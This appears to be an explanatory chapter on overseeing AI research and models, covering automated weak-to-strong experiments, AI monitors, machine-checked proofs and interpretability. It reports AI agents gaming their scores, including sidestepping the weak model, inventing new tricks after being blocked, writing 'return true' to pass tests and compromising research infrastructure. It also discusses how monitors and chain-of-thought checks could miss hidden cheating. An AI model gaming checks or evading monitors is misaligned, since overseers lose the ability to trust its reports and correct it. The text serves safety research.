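The experiment in which Claude agents recovered 97 per cent of a performance gap was about this problem of weak overseers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small model as a stand-in for people and a model with about eight times as many weights as a stand-in for AI that is more capable than its overseers. The weak model labelled examples, such as which of two chat replies was better, and got some of them wrong. The agents had to find ways for the strong model to learn from these labels without copying the mistakes. Their score was

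performance gap recovered = (strong model's result − weak model's result) ÷ (best result − weak model's result),

where the best result is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model got 60 per cent of answers right and the best result was 80 per cent, the two human researchers' 23 per cent would mean a result of 64.6 per cent. The agents' 97 per cent would mean 79.4.

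The researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods. Nine agents, each given a different and deliberately vague starting point, then worked for five days (about 800 hours in total) at a cost of roughly $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had.

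Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. On a set of maths questions, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it had the strong model pick that answer and ignored the weak model. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. They could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the methods to become harder to understand and check if developers reward agents only for results.

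The agents' best method also worked on new sets of problems, where it recovered 94 per cent of the gap on maths and 47 per cent on coding. The second-best recovered 75 per cent on maths but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also trained the full-sized Claude Sonnet 4 with a method that had recovered 78 per cent on the small models, but its score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. They tested only one idea at that scale and suspect they didn't implement it well, so the failure isn't strong evidence that the approach can't work.

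In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test with a full-sized model, in which it asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix faults such as deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on safety benchmarks. The company's normal safety training closed 72 per cent in the released version of Opus 4.8. So a weaker model can help fix a stronger one, at least when a benchmark measures the fault, but some faults are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

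AI systems also did much of the checking in the wider study that included this test. One read every method before the agents tried it. Another read about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the agents still tended to mention it in their written reasoning, but warns that future models may not mention it.

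### Reading only the summary

Nobody had to read all 1,600 records, and with more agents nobody could. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates how large the difference might become. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If 10,000 agents each produce 1,000 tokens a second, the total is

10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10¹² tokens a day.

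A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 10⁸ words a day, or roughly one in every 10,000 words the agents produce. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate and the number of agents grows with it, that share will fall to about one in a million by 2030.

Lermen concludes that people can oversee automated research only through summaries that AI systems write. The systems might produce a million words a day for every hundred that somebody reads. Most of those words would be repetition and failed attempts, and people who run large organisations also rely on short reports. But whoever writes a summary has to decide what matters, and small details can be very important. In the audit example with the crashed test runs, an honest summary could easily have said that the software "handles missing scores" without mentioning that it filled them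 in with the median.

People could also read some of the raw records. As with comprehension audits, a random sample would probably reveal a common flaw but miss a single disastrous decision among a million. People would depend on an AI system to find that decision, as Anthropic's staff already depend on its monitors to flag agent sessions.

That system would have to be competent and honest. Lermen points out that building a reliable AI overseer is one of the aims of safety research, so developers can't assume they will have one when they automate that research. Safety research may also progress more slowly than research on making models more capable, because it is easier to score whether a model solves a coding problem than whether it is honest.

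### Supervising the monitors

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, is more optimistic about how much control people can keep. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), Barak accepts that AI will become far more intelligent than people but denies that people must hand over control. He argues that people, institutions and lawmakers can still choose how to balance efficiency, safety and freedom. He compares this with the American system of government, which has relied on checks and balances rather than on every president being a saint or a genius. In his view, no company, government or AI system should be in charge of everything, however good its intentions.

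Barak's essay is about power in society, but its argument extends to AI development. People could remain accountable for work they can't read by supervising the AI monitors that do read it. They would decide what the monitors look for, decide what happens when they find it, and replace any monitor that did badly. A company could use monitors from several developers so that no single model's judgement was final. This would help less if the models had learned from similar data and missed the same things.

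Barak also wants people to test empirically whether safeguards work, and a monitor can be tested this way. A company could plant 100 known flaws in its agents' work and count how many the monitor reported. If the monitor reported 90, the company could be fairly confident that the monitor catches between 83 and 94 per cent of similar flaws.

Choosing which flaws to plant is difficult. OpenAI's contractors could insert only bugs they could think of, and its later test of the code reviewer included only problems people had already identified. Good results on such tests would justify relying on a monitor to catch familiar mistakes. They would be much weaker evidence that it could catch flaws in the ten-line training rule, because nobody at the company would know what kind of flaw to plant in the rule's forty-page justification.

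## Checking designs by machine-verified proof

A company could have a computer check the forty-page argument instead. Someone, probably an AI agent, would first rewrite it in a formal language, in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program called a proof checker would then test each step and catch a subtle mistake in step 9,000 as easily as a glaring one in step 3. Engineers call this formal verification when the proof shows that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do.

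In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues for having AI systems prove that their code is correct instead of having people review it. It doesn't matter if the system produces nonsense along the way, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and the system will have to try again. The checker also avoids two weaknesses of reviewers, since an AI reviewer can share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code and a fluent explanation can persuade a human one.

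### What people read and what they can skip

Suppose an agent writes a routine that sorts lists of numbers. A first attempt at a specification might require each number in the output to be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no numbers out of order. The checker would accept the proof, and the proof would be correct. Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, because the program could return a row of zeros. The specification needs two conditions:

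1. Each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it.
2. Every number appears in the output exactly as often as in the input.

For the input 3, 1, 3, the only acceptable output is now 1, 3, 3.

The agent might use insertion sort, which takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. The proof would show that inserting a number into a sorted list keeps the list sorted without losing or duplicating anything, then apply this once for each number. Or the agent might use a faster, more complicated method with a proof of 10,000 lines. Either way, the reviewer reads the two conditions and the definitions behind them, such as what "exactly as often" means, and can skip the program and the proof.

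The two conditions don't limit running time. A program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one would meet them, but 20 numbers have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. At a billion orders a second, the program could take 77 years. Reviewers have to notice such omissions themselves, which is fairly easy for sorting because everyone knows what sorting is for.

### The program people have to trust

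Lean, the language used for the Riemann and finite-group proofs, has a small core program called the kernel, and a proof counts only if the kernel accepts it. The tools that find proofs can be huge and unreliable, because the kernel checks everything they produce.

Kleppmann was a little too confident in thinking this made it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof accepted. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. According to Lean's own account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. The release notes from Lean (2026) warn that a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of anything. The developers fixed the bug an hour after they received a minimal example.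 A separately written checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that an attacker could fool both checkers by combining the kernel bug with a different one in nanoda.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls worries that AI agents would exploit such bugs because that was easier than proving what they had been asked to prove. Breitner, who works on Lean, had never seen an agent do this unprompted. The worry was still reasonable, because StrongDM's agents had written "return true" to pass their tests. There are now 36 checkers for Lean proofs, but separately written programs can share faults, as those in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Breitner therefore built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

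### A theorem nobody had read the proof of

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper. The proof itself was a collection of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines in total, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

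At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 20 years of full-time work to read them. Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they had to establish:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
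- The files compile. Dozens of people compiled them and obtained the same exported proof.
- The files prove that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with the theorem Alpöge had proved.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked on an inert export, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

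People also confirmed that the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the individual checks. The nanoda checker processed the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped to check its own proof. That would be a serious weakness in an ordinary review, but here other people ran the same programs on the same files and got the same result, so the evidence doesn't depend on trusting Claude.

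People were certain the proof was correct well before they understood it. Rubinstein has written a guide for human readers with the help of several AI systems. The second version, from November 22, was 265 pages long and still left thirteen intermediate claims unproved. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof with only about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks. At the same rate, one person could read it in about five weeks, although following the ideas would take longer.

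### Mistakes in the statement

It helped Alpöge that experts had agreed on the formal statement before he proved it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easy it is to write the wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses its "natural numbers" type, which includes zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the resulting statement is false.

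Nobody could have proved that version, so someone would have found the mistake. Xena makes a similar point about the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the exceptional groups carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents proved it, because a statement that left out a group would be false and so couldn't be proved.

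Software mostly lacks this protection. If someone forgets a condition in a specification, as in the first attempt at sorting, the specification becomes easier to meet, so the proof still succeeds and nobody gets a warning about the missing condition.

People can also overestimate how much a machine-verified proof covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

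Reading the statement can also take a long time. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib provides. Reading those lines at 200 to 400 an hour would take 25 to 50 hours, not counting any time spent on a proof.

### What engineers have verified

Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software projects. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which controls what other programs can do with the hardware. (This is a different sense of "kernel" from Lean's.) *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about two lines of C per person per working day. The original proof also assumed that the hardware and the compiler worked. Researchers have verified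 compilers separately, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, among the field's first major successes.

AI has made proofs far easier to produce. In October, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. The project turned 239 of these tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each specification requires the program to exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes.

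The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all, but the proofs do. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that it produced about 180 million lines of proof, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library.

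The proofs cover compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But the proofs assume a simplified computer, with a RISC-V processor, a model of how Linux behaves and one thread of execution. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the two companies believe is the first published proof covering everything a Linux process does when it runs a complete program of a common x86 type.

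The specifications are also weak in the same way as the first sorting specification. An image decoder that ignored the image and exited immediately would never crash, so it would pass unless the original test also checked the result. This matters because Claude patched some of the programs before proving them safe. Someone has to check that each patch fixed the bug without removing the feature that contained it.

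Verified software can still have bugs in the parts that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a data compression library. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the verified program needed to run.

Engineers can test a specification as well as read it. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it followed a formal account of how the standard interpreter behaves. Claude's interpreter and the standard one then ran more than 1.7 million random programs. They agreed on 99.95 per cent, and the differences were known edge cases. This kind of test works only if there is already something to compare the new software with.

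Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Their company sells verification services, but the cases above support their conclusion. They discuss an experiment by Boris Cherny, in which Claude wrote a formal model of the code behind Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. The experiment led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs. Tolmach and Klaus praise this as a way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't establish that the toolkit is correct.

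### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of assurance from software to what AI systems do in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call for three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
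- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which people can audit, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a probability. In that case the verifier has to show that

P(the system violates the specification, given the world model) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest risk that people are willing to accept.

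For an AI system that controls a power grid, the world model covers how current flows, how quickly generators can respond and how much demand might vary, and the specification is that no line ever carries more than its rated load. The verifier can check each schedule the neural network proposes before anyone carries it out, and switch to a simple backup controller if the proof fails, so it doesn't necessarily have to prove anything about the network itself. In their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro likewise argued that people could safely use the work of an AI far smarter than themselves if it had to supply proofs that a simple program could check.

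Critics doubt that anyone can supply the first two components outside narrow settings. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that proofs apply to models and not directly to the world, and that nobody has sufficiently detailed models of systems like human biology. For example, a company that builds a machine to make DNA to order could prove that the machine never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens. But to prove that the machine never makes anything dangerous, the company would need a model that predicts what any sequence would do inside a human body. And nobody has written a specification for a general assistant that forbids it to manipulate people but allows it to persuade someone to see a doctor.

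The proposal addresses part of this. Instead of predicting exactly what will happen, a world model can be conservative and allow for more possibilities than will ever occur, much as an engineer designs a bridge for heavier traffic than anyone expects. Developers could also begin with limited settings such as power grids, and use AI to help write the models and specifications. The plan is good for power grids but much less convincing for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because a model that allowed for everything they might do in response would rule out almost every reply.

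The results of 2025 and 2026 strengthen one part of the proponents' case, since proofs that would once have taken experts decades now take weeks or days. They provide little evidence about the other components, because in each case people had settled what counted as correct before an AI system proved anything. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, the 123 libraries already had tests, and Claude's Python interpreter had a standard interpreter to imitate.

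### Proofs about neural networks

If the verifier can't check each output, it has to prove something about the network. Many networks are built from neurons that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose two such neurons each pass on the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The answer is always zero. But a verifier that records only a range for each neuron has two separate ranges from 0 to 1, so it can prove only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer. If each layer doubled the range, 50 layers would make it about 10¹⁵ times too wide.

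A more exact verifier can consider separately what happens when each neuron passes on its number and when it outputs zero. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of these cases. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues found a way to skip most of the combinations and tested it on 300-neuron networks from an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. They proved, for example, that within certain ranges of distance and speed, a network wouldn't report that the way was clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

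Those networks had five inputs, each with a definite physical meaning, such as the distance to the other aircraft. A language model has billions of weights and takes text as input. Even with a much faster verifier, developers would have to specify, for example, which texts count as a request for help with a crime.

Before working on the 123 libraries, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal studied proofs about very small networks built like language models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they and their colleagues proved how accurately such networks pick the largest of a few numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network worked. Without that understanding, a proof comes closer to trying every input, which is impossible for a large model. Developers may therefore have to understand a network before they can prove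 much about it, whereas mathematicians could be certain of the Riemann hypothesis before they understood its proof.

### The layers that proof can cover

Proof is most useful for the parts of an AI design that are ordinary software, such as the programs that move data between chips, store the weights and keep agents in their sandboxes. Agents have compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, so a proof that an agent can't write outside its own folder would clearly be valuable.

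Rules about who may do what suit machine-verified proof especially well, because they are short and people can say exactly what they want from them. Amazon's cloud business has used Lean to prove security properties of a model of Cedar, a language for writing such rules, and then tested the production code against the model. An AI company could similarly try to prove that no agent has permission to edit a monitor's logs, though an agent could still persuade an employee to edit them.

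A proof could also show that a fast version of a network's arithmetic routines matches the readable version, but the specification has to allow for rounding differences. In the usual 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0 if the computer adds first and as 1 if it subtracts first, so someone has to decide how much difference is acceptable.

Proofs about training code can cover what the code does, but not what the model learns when it runs. Developers who use GRAM, a method that assigns each category of training data to its own module, could prove that a batch labelled as virology changes only the weights it is supposed to change, but they couldn't prove that the rest of the model contains no knowledge of virology.

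The ten-line training rule has the same problem. Its forty-page argument might establish that if the error changes smoothly enough as the weights change, the new rule reduces it faster than the old one. If an agent rewrote the argument in Lean, the company could be sure that this conclusion follows, and its engineers would need to read only one sentence and some definitions instead of forty pages. They would still have to judge whether the condition holds for the network they are training. The theorem also covers only how fast the error falls, so it could be correct even if the new rule made the finished model more likely to deceive people. Nobody could add a condition against that without a formal definition of deception.

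## Building networks that people can read

People can often recognise a lie without being able to define lying. If engineers could read a trained network as they read code, they might find the part that produces deceptive answers without first writing a formal definition of deception. But engineers don't design a network's inner workings, which develop during training, so they usually have to work out what the network does afterwards. Some researchers would rather choose architectures and training methods that produce readable networks.

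### Explaining a finished network

An explanation of a finished network can look convincing and still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict emotional situations, because it tested many spots without allowing for chance. If each of 10,000 spots has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about ten will produce one. Several popular methods for explaining networks have a similar weakness, because they can produce plausible explanations of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

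The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against such explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An explanation that is simpler than the model must sometimes differ from it, since otherwise it could replace the model. If it matches the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and someone relying on it won't know which cases those are. Rudin gave the example of a method that highlighted almost the same parts of a photograph as evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and for the label "flute".

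Rudin wanted people to use models simple enough to need no explanation. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin described a short rule that did about as well as COMPAS on data from Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can work through this rule and point out any errors in the court's data, such as a wrong age.

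Results like this weaken the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. But they come from problems where people already understand the inputs, such as age or number of earlier offences. A language model takes in word fragments, and no four-line rule can predict the next one well. To apply Rudin's idea to images or text, developers need something people can understand between the raw input and the simple rule.

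### Predictions that pass through named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their tasks was to grade arthritis from X-rays of knees:

1. Doctors label the training images with concepts they use themselves, such as bone spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones.
2. A neural network learns to predict these concepts from an image.
3. A smaller model learns to predict the grade from the concepts alone, without access to the image.
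4. When the system is in use, a doctor can look at the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong, which changes the grade.

Suppose the smaller model adds one grade for narrowing and half a grade for spurs. If the network reports both, the grade is 1.5. A doctor who sees that the spur is a smudge can set the spur value to zero, which lowers the grade to 1. On knee images, these models were about as accurate as an ordinary network, and correcting two concepts noticeably reduced their errors. They were somewhat less accurate than an ordinary network on photographs of birds.

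The network that finds the concepts is still opaque, so people have to trust that a high score for "bone spurs" means bone spurs. Later researchers found that the scores can carry other information too. A doctor would treat scores of 0.71 and 0.72 as the same, but during training the network can learn to use the difference to encode an unrelated fact about the image that helps predict the grade.

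Developers have since put concept layers into language models. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes models of this kind that classify and generate text, and in 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a general language model with eight billion weights. Nobody can list every concept that a model needs to write English, so Steerling-8B combines concepts that people named with others that emerged in training. A reader learns less from the named concepts as the model relies more on the unnamed ones. An overseer would also want "deception" among the named concepts, and developers would need good labelled examples of it. They lacked such examples for GRAM's modules too.

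### A network made mostly of zeros

Developers can do without concept labels if the network has few enough connections for people to follow. In an ordinary, or "dense", network, a neuron typically takes thousands of inputs, and the effect of one connection depends on all the others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models trained at OpenAI with most of their weights set to zero, which is equivalent to removing those connections. The models were otherwise close to standard transformers, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models.

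Training begins with all the connections in place. After each update, the training program keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer and fewer weights during the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. Because the program removes connections during training rather than afterwards, the network learns to predict text with few of them.

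Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For every task, they searched for the smallest "circuit", or set of neurons and connections, that could do the task alone. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value. The circuit then had to give the right continuation a probability of roughly 86 per cent.

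Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they froze only the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, and performance on the task collapsed. Together these tests are much better evidence than a plausible explanation of what a neuron does, although Gao and colleagues concede that freezing parts of the network at their average values is an imperfect test.

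### How one circuit closes a quotation

In Python, a piece of text can open with a single or a double quotation mark and has to close with the same kind. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes, which are neurons and other points where the network holds a number, and nine connections. It works in two steps:

1. In an early layer, a "detector" neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A "type" neuron becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
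2. A later layer contains an attention head, a component that copies information from one position in the text to another. The head uses the detector to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the type neuron from there to the end of the text. A positive value makes a double mark more likely to come next, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

For a word in single quotation marks, the detector might be 1 at the opening mark and 0 everywhere else, while the type neuron is −1 at that mark. The head copies the −1, and the network closes the quotation with a single mark. An engineer can check all nine connections by hand and predict that reversing the sign of the copied value would make the network close with the wrong mark.

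A circuit for nested lists is a better example of how such knowledge can be used. The network has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and the network uses two closing brackets when the average is high. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 100 give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the network to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, so reading the sparse network also revealed a fault in them.

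Gao and colleagues analysed three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They doubt that anyone could easily have traced the bracket circuit without knowing the task in advance, because its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. This seriously limits the method's use for oversight, since overseers most need to find behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

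### The cost of sparsity

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips multiply complete grids of numbers very fast, and scattered zeros save them little work. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas some current models have trillions of weights. They found that making a sparse network wider without adding nonzero weights improved both its ability and its readability, but they still think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones.

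The researchers hope to use sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activity and a dense model's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation type and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with the other mark. A company could train a sparse model this way on a narrow set of texts, such as ones that bear on deception, instead of paying to make a whole model sparse. So far the method has worked on four-layer models and punctuation.

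Sparsity may also let people understand a network's individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained on their own, far more than in a dense model. A weight in a dense network tends to take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

### Whether ordinary networks are already readable

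Some researchers now think dense networks were never as tangled as they looked. The classic evidence for tangling was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network with too few neurons for its concepts represents several unrelated concepts with the same neuron. In 2023, an OpenAI project found that only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many researchers therefore trained additional networks to separate the concepts, and the 30 million features that Amodei described came from such work.

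*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and helped discover some of the classic examples. He now treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves, and estimates that about 90 per cent of the halves in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many neurons with seemingly unrelated jobs acquired them gradually. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

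Cammarata also retrained the old image network with ordinary architectural improvements, which engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn, not to make them readable. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but after the retraining between 99 and 100 per cent were, with the same network size and amount of training data. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic deliberately made a language model more readable by changing a formula inside its neurons. The change raised the share of neurons that people could quickly make sense of from 35 to 60 per cent without hurting performance, though it may have made some other concepts harder to find.

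Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) followed it with measurements on a newer Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They gave an AI judge a written description of a neuron and asked whether the neuron would activate in a given passage. The judge was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random text. But if a neuron activates strongly in only one passage out of 1,000, a judge that is wrong about 5 per cent of the others will raise about 50 false alarms for every correct one. The descriptions also helped the researchers write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which would be difficult with a wrong description. Some neurons, however, were genuinely mixed.

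Research from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports the optimists in a different way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see two unrelated jobs. In Shone and Dunlap's samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

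Even if people can read a network's neurons, they may not be able to read the information passed between them. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that concepts probably don't overlap in the neurons, but expects the network to compress them in the shared list of numbers that passes between layers, which would make that list harder to understand than the neurons.

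Other researchers think the excitement has gone too far. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, includes several of their reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. This is compatible with Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent, just as someone can look up nine tenths of the words in a foreign contract and still not understand what it commits them to.

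### From neurons to a whole network

A model uses many neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs by switching off the weakest ones until the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 for each token and the largest about 286,000. At a minute per neuron, a person would need about 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to go through the neurons the largest model used on a single token.

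For a narrow question, the number can be far smaller. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on one grammar task. But a model's decision to report or hide a mistake in its own work might involve much of what it has learned about people, code and rules. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. A network like that could resemble the military programs that worried Weizenbaum, which nobody understood as a whole even though people could read every line.

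Overseers can still learn something useful from a network's individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had undergone extra training. Most of the methods they examined for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A company that tested only the model's answers might have believed the knowledge was gone. However, neurons were usually worse at recognising harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

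### Reasoning that a model writes down

The most readable part of a current model is the text it produces while working on a problem, called its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the architecture makes this text informative. In a standard transformer, information passes through the layers in one direction and can return to an early layer only through the written text. A model with 100 layers can therefore do at most about 100 consecutive steps before it has to write something down, so a calculation that needs 10,000 has to pass through the text about 100 times.

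The model could use words as a private code, but it first learned from human writing and mostly uses them in their ordinary sense. Its chain of thought can leave out relevant information, so a harmless-looking one is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Reading this text has still helped developers catch models that were exploiting flaws in their scoring, because the models' chains of thought often described the exploit.

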